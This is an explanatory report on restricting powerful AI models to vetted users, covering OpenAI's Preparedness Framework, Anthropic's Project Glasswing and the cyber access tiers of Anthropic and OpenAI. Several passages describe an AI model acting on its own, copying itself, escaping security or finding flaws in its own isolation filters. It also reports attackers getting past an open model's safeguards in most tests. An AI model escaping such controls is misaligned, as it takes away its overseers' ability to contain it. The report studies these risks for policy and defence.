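# Restricting powerful AI models to trusted users: which risks it reduces, which it does not, and when physical isolation is needed

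## The proposal of 2023 and the objection to it

Vetted access means giving a powerful AI model only to people or organisations that its developer, or a government, has checked. OpenAI (2023) proposed it as a safeguard on 18 December 2023 in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. One rule barred the release of any model that still scored "high" for risk with its safeguards in place. In brackets after that rule, OpenAI added that "a potentially effective mitigation in this context could be restricting deployment to trusted parties", implying that a model too dangerous for the public might be safe enough for vetted users.

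In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted only part of this. He thought the restriction could work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and perhaps against cyberattacks. He rejected it for persuasion and autonomy unless the trusted parties were "very narrow" and the arrangement included "things like air gapping". An air-gapped system has no physical network connection to others, so data moves between them only when a person carries it. Mowshowitz wrote of "restricting development", but the remark makes sense only as a comment on deployment, since it appears under the heading "Deployment Restrictions", directly below OpenAI's clause on release. The seven cases that follow, most from 2025 and 2026, test his claim.

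Deployment means making a trained model available for use, as opposed to training or improving it. A trusted party is a person or organisation whose identity, purpose and security the developer or a government has checked before giving access. Companies also call this vetted access "trusted access", and they may apply it to a whole model or only to a version with fewer safeguards. They often divide it into access tiers, each with its own entry checks, permitted uses and remaining blocks. Many of those blocks come from safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that stop requests or answers they classify as dangerous. None of this is possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and the developer cannot control who uses them.

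### What counted as high risk

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk in 2023: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials), persuasion and model autonomy. It planned to grade each as low, medium, high or critical, once for the model without safeguards and once with them. It would release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below in every category, and would develop it further only if every such score was high or below. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them.

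A model was rated high in cybersecurity if, equipped with software tools, it could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and build demonstration attacks on them without human help. It was also rated high if it could carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan. Few people can produce an exploit that takes over a phone without any action by its owner, and OpenAI was concerned that a model that produced such exploits would put them within reach of attackers of many skill levels. The capability is dual use, meaning that it serves both protective and harmful ends, because a program's maker and an intruder both need to find the same flaw, one to repair it and the other to get in.

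A model was rated high in CBRN if an expert could use it to develop a new kind of threat, or if anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course in biology, could use it to create a known one. Both criteria were based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing a task compared with the other resources that person has, such as textbooks and search engines. A model that only helped existing experts with known threats was rated medium, and OpenAI considered that risk limited because such people already had considerable expertise and a reputation. By that reasoning, if a model can guide novices but its developer gives it only to established scientists, the risk falls to roughly the medium level. The reasoning does not apply to a model that helps an expert invent a new pathogen, because experts are the people vetting lets in.

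For persuasion, the "high" level meant that a model could produce text or hold conversations as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent". OpenAI was thinking of elections. It argued that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human effort, and that a model could produce it at almost no cost. Mowshowitz found "country-wide change agent" an odd phrase and asked for a measurable standard, such as how many people a model must persuade, of what, and under which conditions.

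A model reached high in autonomy when it could do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a company's real code that would be a significant step towards improving itself. It reached critical when it could survive and copy itself in the outside world, escape the security then in place, or conduct AI research with no human involved. OpenAI's description of this category included both people who direct an adaptable system to do harm and systems that act without direction. The difference is decisive for vetting. A user who directs an autonomous system to do harm is misusing it, and a check on users can in principle prevent that. From here on, autonomy risk means harm that starts with actions the model takes that no user asked for. Persuasion risk means harm from content or conversation that a model produces and that changes what people believe or do.

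The method in the 2023 text could not measure the effect of restricting a model to trusted parties. OpenAI planned to score a model with safeguards by running the same tests again on the safeguarded model. But restricting who may use a model does not change the model, so the score would stay the same however carefully OpenAI chose its users. In the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called this procedure "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. It also stated that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability, which is the premise that vetted access depends on.

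### Why Mowshowitz divided the list

Mowshowitz gave no argument in that sentence, but he gave most of one elsewhere in the post. He was less directly worried about OpenAI's own employees having access to a system with CBRN capabilities, and he could imagine a system at the critical level that stayed safe as long as nobody provoked it. Someone has to want a CBRN weapon before the system can help make one, and a developer can try to deny that person access.

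He considered persuasion a different kind of risk because reading the output is itself dangerous. He thought no interaction was safe with a system anywhere near OpenAI's critical level, which meant the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. A background check does not make a scientist or an official harder to persuade. He also expected that any system with some persuasive skill would find people willing to help it gain more. He held that a system at the critical level for autonomy should not be connected to anything.

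Most of these remarks concern models at the critical level, but OpenAI had proposed restricting access to trusted parties for models at the high level. His case is therefore strongest for models one level above those in dispute. A model only as persuasive as a successful national campaigner may pose little danger to the trusted user, so the objection has to rest on the danger to the people that user addresses.

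Mowshowitz's "perhaps" for cyber also has a basis in the post. He considered a hypothetical model that would let many people of ordinary skill carry out valuable attacks with modest effort, and he did not want attackers to get it at the same time as the defenders of important systems. Vetted access can give defenders a head start, which is the time between trusted parties getting a capability and others getting an equal one. But he also wrote that an air gap was appropriate "at a bare minimum" for a system capable of highly effective cyberattacks. Cyber capability falls on both sides of his line because a person can use it as a tool and an autonomous system can use it to get past the controls on that system.

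### Origins in structured access

Developers were limiting access to their models before 2023. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, starting with the smallest version, because it feared misuse of the full one. Users downloaded each version, so the company could not take it back. In 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved users reach it through a web page or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this practice and set out a theory of it. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a system and its user that prevents harmful use and also prevents the user from escaping the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the system. Shevlane classed vetting as a procedural use control. For example, a developer that does not want its model to give medical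 diagnoses can reject applicants who plan to use it for that, instead of removing medicine from the training data. He compared the arrangement to laboratories that synthesise DNA to order and screen their customers' requests. He argued that handing out selected parts of a model is a poor substitute, because recipients get either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything, and can pass on what they have. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can require a login, monitor how people use the model, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

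### How far a smaller group lowers the risk

A short calculation gives a sense of what vetting can achieve. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that each of N users misuses a model in a given year with probability p, and that the users act independently. One user refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one misuse in the year is therefore

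1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is very nearly N times p when N times p is small, so halving the group nearly halves the risk. As N times p grows large, the probability approaches 1.

| Invented situation | Users | Yearly chance of misuse per user | Chance of at least one misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 63% |
| Small group, no more malicious than the public | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.02% |
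| Small group, malicious people 100 times as common, no vetting | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| The same applicants, vetting stops 90% of the malicious ones | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| The same vetting, larger programme | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% |

Most of the fall from 63% comes from the smaller size of the group. The quality of the vetting also matters, because a restricted model attracts people who want it for what it can do, and malicious people are likely to be more common among applicants than among the public. If they are a hundred times as common, vetting that catches nine in ten of them still leaves a rate ten times that of the public. As the bottom row shows, expanding the programme fiftyfold with equally good checks raises the yearly chance from 0.2% to almost 10%.

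Misuse may also follow a leak, in which thieves copy the model's parameters or a trusted organisation loses control of its account. If the yearly chance of a leak to someone outside the group is 5%, and such a person misuses the model one time in ten, leaks add 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, to the yearly risk. Adding the 0.2% from the 2,000 vetted users gives a total of about 0.7%. Halving the chance of a leak, with no change to vetting, would reduce this total to 0.45%, while perfect vetting would reduce it only to 0.5%. Under these assumptions, the developer should improve security before it adds more searching questions for applicants. Mowshowitz made a related point when he asked OpenAI to give more weight to protecting its models from theft.

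The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. Users do not act independently if one of them finds a way round the safeguards and shares it. Some misuses also do more harm than others. A trusted laboratory has equipment and skilled staff, so one bad actor inside it may do more damage than a hundred amateurs. Finally, p should count only harm that the model makes possible, because a person who would have succeeded with a textbook adds nothing to the risk of releasing the model.

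### What a check on users leaves untouched

The calculation covers one developer's model. If another company releases an equally capable model to ten million people, the chance of at least one misuse in a year returns to 63%, however strict the first company has been. The first company's restrictions only delay that risk. If the rival releases its model after six months, the chance of at least one misuse over the year is about 40%, most of it from the second half. OpenAI addressed this situation in 2025 under the term "marginal risk". It may lower its own safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI thereby acknowledged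 that one company's restrictions lose much of their effect once others do without them.

The formula also leaves out people who are not users. A check that stops someone from building a weapon with a model's help still protects the potential victims. Persuasion is harder to address this way, because one checked user can reach millions of readers, so the size of the audience matters at least as much as N. That user may also pass every test of identity and purpose, since a political campaign or an advertising agency is a lawful customer with a lawful aim.

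If p describes the intentions of users, harm that starts with the model does not depend on it. A model may take a damaging step that nobody requested as readily for an honest user as for a dishonest one, and it may do so inside the developer's own offices before any customer has access. Fewer users still mean fewer occasions for such a step, whether or not the developer can trust them.

OpenAI's second framework makes the same division, listing safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own. "Trust-based Access" appears only in the list for malicious users. The safeguards against a misaligned model are evidence that the model cannot act autonomously, evidence that its values are sound or that it follows instructions, close oversight of its actions, and a system design that denies it the means to do harm. OpenAI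 added that refusals and usage monitoring, both from the list for malicious users, could also help restrain a misaligned model, but it did not say this about trust-based access. By 2025, the company's position was close to Mowshowitz's, at least on autonomy.

The measures OpenAI listed under system design include limits on internet access, credentials and files. These are forms of software isolation, in which settings and filters cut a system off while its machines remain physically connected. Mowshowitz had asked for air gapping. A model skilled at finding flaws in software is the kind most likely to find one in the filters.

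### The measure in current rules

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, gives vetted access a firmer place than the bracketed remark of 2023 did. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability, along with most of the old autonomy category, to a list for further research, and it removed persuasion. Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

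Before it releases a model with high capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI must show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk of misuse. It can do so by arguing that the people who gain access will not use the model to cause severe harm. OpenAI listed possible supports for that argument: established customer relationships, identity checks that make users traceable, barriers that stop a banned user from opening new accounts, and conditions that vary by user, such as limits on the number of requests. It suggested only one way to test whether these measures work, which is to widen the group step by step and watch for abuse. A developer therefore learns mostly after granting access whether a user deserves trust. OpenAI suggested more tests for its other safeguards, such as having testers attack a model's refusals and count their successes, or try to open accounts without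 detection.

OpenAI was still using this framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company would revise the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. To develop stronger models safely, OpenAI relied on monitoring, alignment work and limits on what its systems can reach, none of which checks users. By 28 September, it was working on a framework to codify its training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, similarly arranges safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models used inside the company,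 and protection against both misuse and misalignment once outside users have access.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes this measure as an option. Independent experts wrote the voluntary code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to cover only about five to fifteen companies. A company that signs the code must identify the large-scale risks of its model, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the possible safeguards include "staging the access to the model".

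In such staging, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it, a company can first open its API to registered users, then widen access after successfully monitoring how they use the model. Registration alone is a weaker barrier than vetting, since a person can register under their real name and still intend to misuse the model. Much therefore depends on what each company asks of the people it admits. The code leaves companies considerable discretion. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory defines and justifies its own risk levels and describes in its own framework which safeguards it would need at each level.

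## Claude Mythos: withholding a model that finds software flaws

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly than a registration requirement would. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it did not plan to release the model to the public and would instead give it to about 50 organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model on their own code and on open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source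 security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. Anthropic was therefore choosing partners largely for the importance of the software they look after, and honesty alone would not have qualified a company.

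### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its skill in cybersecurity to its general ability to write code and reason about it. In the weeks before the announcement, the company had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux into an exploit, a working attack, that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic reported that the model did nearly all of this without human steering. This capability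 is close to what OpenAI's 2023 framework had described as high risk in cybersecurity.

Anthropic argued that only a few people used to have the expertise for such work, and that the model sharply reduced the cost and skill needed. The company also warned of a coming wave of models able to exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders", in a draft blog post it accidentally made public in March (Fortune, 2026).

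A developer could instead release the model with classifiers that block attacks. Anthropic said in May and again in June that it had no safeguards strong enough, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Attackers and defenders use the same capability, so blocking strict enough to stop attackers also shuts out defenders. Checking who the user is can provide information that the request does not contain.

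### The head-start argument

The case for giving such a model to defenders first has four steps, and each depends on conditions that can fail.

1. The same capability finds flaws for attackers and defenders. Withholding it matters only if it goes beyond what attackers can already do with public models and their own skill.
2. Defenders get it before attackers do. Outsiders must not get into the programme, no rival may release an equal model too soon, and the chosen defenders must look after the software that attackers would target.
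3. Defenders repair what they find. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the software and write a patch, and then users have to install it.
4. Attackers who later get an equal model find less. For this, two searches with similar models must turn up mostly the same flaws, and new code must not add flaws as fast as defenders remove them.

A rough formula helps to compare these conditions. Let f be the share of flaws that defenders find, out of all those an attacker with an equal model would later find. Let r be the share of these that they patch, and i the share of affected machines on which someone installs the patch. If all flaws are equally serious and the shares do not influence each other, the attacker still finds

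1 − f × r × i

of the original openings. Take invented values of 90% for discovery, 90% for patching and 50% for installation. About 60% of the openings remain. If defenders patch only 10% of what they find, 95.5% remain, and a perfect search that found every flaw would bring this down only to 95%. A better model for defenders thus achieves little if the patches do not follow.

### What the partners and Anthropic found

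There are four sets of figures, and they count different things. The first two appeared on 22 May in the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One covers what the partners found in their own software, and the other covers Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The third comes from a survey of partners, whose results Anthropic published in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported these results, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds the number of patches and notes that only 33 organisations supplied the data. The fourth is Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for its open-source work, last updated on 2 November.

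| Period and scope | Flaws counted | Who judged them | High or critical | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 22 May, about 50 partners | More than 10,000 | The partners | All | No total published |
| To 22 May, open source | 530 reported to maintainers | Security firms or maintainers where possible, otherwise Claude | All | 75 (14%) |
| April to July, 33 partners, plus Anthropic's scans to October | 129,000 plus 5,500 | Partners for their own findings | More than 33,000 (about 25%) | More than 9,300 (about 7%) |
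| To 2 November, open source | 5,087 reported to maintainers | Security firms for 1,862, no independent check for 3,225 | All severities mixed | 629 (12%) |

The percentages in the third row use the combined total of 134,500. They are approximate because partners may not have rated every flaw and a single patch can repair several. Even if each of the 9,300 patches had repaired a different high or critical flaw, they would cover only about 28% of the 33,000.

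Anthropic called the survey total an undercount and expected the true figure to be at least five times higher. The 33 organisations that answered were about a sixth of the roughly 200 that had joined by then, so scaling up in proportion gives a similar multiple. This scaling is valid only if the other members found as much on average as those that answered. They may have found less, because many had joined in June and had less time, and organisations with impressive results have more reason to report them.

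Nobody outside the programme can check the partners' figures. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He found something "fishy" in the data, noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic said it withheld them because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers. It follows a convention under which finders usually publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each report on its open-source findings, so that outsiders can later check that it did not alter the text, but no such record exists for the 129,000.

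The open-source findings have had more outside scrutiny. By November, the security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed as real bugs. That rate covers only about 17% of the candidates, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, and the confirmed bugs include duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

Severity ratings held up less well. Of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, reviewers agreed with that rating for 62.4%. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A high share is expected because Anthropic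 prioritises serious findings for reporting, but the gap suggests that the model overstates severity in roughly four cases out of ten. If partners relied on its ratings in October, the 33,000 figure is also too high.

Some maintainers had worse experiences. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, said in May that he had received five findings described as confirmed, but that hours of checking left only one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck later counted 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's open-source scanner. The project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

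### Where repairs stall

In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. A head start of a few months is therefore ample for fixing one flaw, but many flaws reported together can pile up. Someone has to reproduce each flaw and someone else has to design a fix, and open-source projects often have few people for either task. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

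By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so are duplicates. Others are real flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported because it lacked the capacity. In October it began to offer projects an optional scanning service that sends them unchecked reports. This shortens the queue at the security firms but adds to the maintainers' backlog.

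The pace of patching is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the total number of patches at 217 and counted only 15 new ones between September and November, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Garrity had noted that the same total was 421 in September, so on that measure maintainers patched about 200 flaws in two months, compared with VulnCheck's 15. Even at that rate, patching the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take well over three years, although some will turn out to be false alarms and others have reached maintainers only recently.

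Organisations repair flaws faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the company's usual number of patches. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to companies, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's dashboard and VulnCheck's count both understate the programme's benefit because they omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. The head-start argument is stronger for these companies than for the volunteer projects whose code many of them use.

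A patch protects only the machines that install it, and it can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw. On 21 October, the developers of the web language PHP repaired a serious flaw. *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026), by the internet measurement company IPinfo, tracked 87,865 websites that did not yet show the fixed version. Where a hosting company installs updates for its customers, about 96% of the sites showed it within two days. On cloud servers where each owner installs updates, the share was 13% after two days and 23% after two weeks. Five days after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency listed the flaw as used in attacks. IPinfo does not link the flaw to Mythos, but fixes for any flaws that Glasswing finds in such software have to reach the same servers.

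VulnCheck also argued that the danger was exaggerated. It had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks using only two of them. But attacks could be rare either because the programme gave defenders time to repair the flaws first, or because attackers never wanted to use them.

### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. By that estimate, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview on these tasks between early August and early November, counting from its announcement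 on 7 April.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and wrote on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They reported that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. ExploitBench measures whether models can build working attacks on known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is too small to rank one above the other. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while its predecessor and Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in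 none.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and had reason to stress the danger of a rival that releases its model openly. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had published its own assessment twelve days earlier, which also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The two models may still differ in ways that one benchmark does not measure, such as their ability to find subtle flaws in large codebases.

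The public head start was therefore about four months, plus the several weeks for which some partners had used the model before April. By early October, two months after the head start ended, the partners in the survey and Anthropic had found 134,500 flaws and released patches for perhaps 7% of them. Anyone who searched the same software with GLM-5.3 could still have found most of what Glasswing had found, unless the unrepaired flaws were mainly minor or in systems that outsiders cannot reach. Partners kept a lead in model capability, since they had moved on to Mythos 5 and later Mythos 5.1. Vetted access can keep defenders one model ahead of the public indefinitely, but it does not reduce the risk from unrepaired flaws that last spring's model can find.

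### Unauthorised users on the first day

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the programme, and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. The account, carried in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), rested on documents and one person familiar with the matter. Fortune (2026), citing the same report, added that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access.

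Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

No harm has been reported. That was because of these users' intentions, since Anthropic had not screened them and evidently did not know about them for two weeks. A criminal group with the same access would have had the model as early as the banks and browser makers did. The Glasswing partners were among the most closely vetted customers of any AI company, but the outsiders reportedly got in through a supplier, which no check on those customers would have covered. According to the published account, the outsiders did not copy the model, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

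### Whether public models could do the same

Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic conceded in May that many generally available models can find large numbers of them. State of AI, an anonymous newsletter and a weak source, reported that the security firm AISLE had reproduced discoveries from Anthropic's announcement with older and cheaper public models. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, because the tester already knows there is something to find. But according to VulnCheck, AISLE also found and repaired a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, well before Anthropic reported it.

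Anthropic replies that Mythos Preview finds more sophisticated flaws and is much better at turning them into attacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier, though it may also have searched harder the second time. The evidence that Mythos Preview is better at building attacks is firmer. The UK AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and it also scored highest on two new academic benchmarks for building exploits. The anonymous newsletter likewise argued that any competent attacker could already find flaws, and that the real change in 2026 was AI building attacks autonomously.

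If that is right, the reason to withhold the model is mostly its ability to write exploits, while defenders benefit mostly from its ability to find flaws, which public models already offered. Exploits also help defenders somewhat, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and serious, which saves maintainers from spending hours on false leads as Stenberg did.

Rediscovery also helps show whether repairs would leave attackers fewer flaws to find. Garrity listed 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and the OpenSSL case is similar. When different searchers keep finding the same flaws, a repair by one of them removes a flaw that the next attacker could have found. The overlap also means that some attackers may already have found those flaws without Mythos. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second report of a bug that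 Anthropic had already found, so VulnCheck misread the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates when it cited them as further evidence that others were finding flaws first.

### Defenders outside the programme

Roughly 200 organisations had access by June. Anthropic wrote that month that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A hospital or small software company outside the programme had to wait for others to repair the products it used, while attackers could read in the announcements what would soon be possible. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to move faster than anyone can patch.

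Secrecy among the partners could make this worse. In May the US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks, according to Quartz (2026).

Glasswing's partners maintain shared software, so a repair in Linux or in a browser protects everyone who installs it, including people outside Glasswing. This is why Anthropic selected partners by how many people depend on their code. The approach helps less with software that only one organisation uses, and even less when owners do not install updates.

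Anthropic also widened access indirectly. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security so that customers could have the model scan their code. A US government order had kept this successor model from users for a time in June. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the addition together with a $35 million fund for open-source security. A scanning product gives customers less capability than open access does, because they receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs and cannot direct the model at will.

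Giving more people direct access increases the number who might misuse the model or lose control of an account, but delaying access leaves more defenders without it. The release of GLM-5.3 strengthened the case for admitting more people, because attackers could now download a similar model. A week after publishing its tests of GLM-5.3, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three access tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened this programme to applications from security professionals.

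## Access tiers for verified security professionals

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company expanded in October 2026, gives approved users models that block fewer of their requests. According to CNA, it combines Glasswing with an older program of the same name, which had loosened the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. OpenAI runs a comparable system called Daybreak. Both companies decide what a model will do partly by who is asking, because a criminal and a tester hired by a server's owner may send identical requests.

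People without approval still get some help. Anthropic's public model Claude Opus 5 could search source code for flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Its classifiers blocked exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to check its defences) and the search for flaws in compiled programs. Many professional testers are paid to do this work. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8. Programmers could therefore examine code they could read, often their own, but had more trouble examining someone else's finished product.

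OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme by December 2025. Its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into prepared systems, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The resulting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, later became part of Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the programme's access levels with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw unless the user had trusted access, and even then it declined to run the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, prepared the attack and tried it on a local test server. The prompt contained no evidence that the user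 had permission to attack the site, so OpenAI was relying on its earlier checks.

A developer can switch off its classifiers for one customer, but a refusal that the model learned in training applies to every customer, so removing it requires a differently trained model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models answered advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The public GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, and approval for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, raised this only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, answered 95.0%.

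### The tiers compared

The rules below come mainly from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help pages. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describes what Anthropic still blocks at the Red Team level. A red team imitates attackers to test defences. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses to log in. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and it is phishing-resistant if that proof does not work on a fake login page.

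| | Anthropic: Defense | Anthropic: Red Team | Anthropic: Specialized | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations, up to 75 users | Organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users | Organisations and adults | Organisations |
| What the company checks | Identity or business registration, type of work | The same, plus evidence of a testing record or security programme | The same, plus authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government | Identity, purpose, risk, value to defence | The same, with stronger verification |
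| What the model will do | Analyse malware, investigate incidents, confirm flaws | Also run penetration tests and write exploits | Also test critical infrastructure and research the most severe techniques | Analyse malware, review code, check patches | Also write exploits and run penetration tests, using specialised models |
| What stays blocked | Most offensive work | Ransomware, tests of high-risk safety systems, physical harm | Fewest blocks, but the usage policy applies | Most advanced offensive requests | Some high-risk requests |
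| Login security | MFA, with keys that expire within seven days; from 15 December, phishing-resistant MFA and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant MFA, company devices, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection | For individuals, a physical security key | Separate rules for organisations |
| Data retention | Required, with exemptions for some organisations | Same as Defense | Same as Defense | Approval includes no exemption | Approval includes no exemption |
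| Approved networks | None stated | Controls on outgoing connections | Controls on outgoing connections | None stated | For GPT-6 Cyber, only listed internet addresses |

In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data or devices. All three tiers include the same models, including the Mythos models. A freelance researcher with Defense Access can therefore use a Mythos model, but classifiers still block most offensive work.

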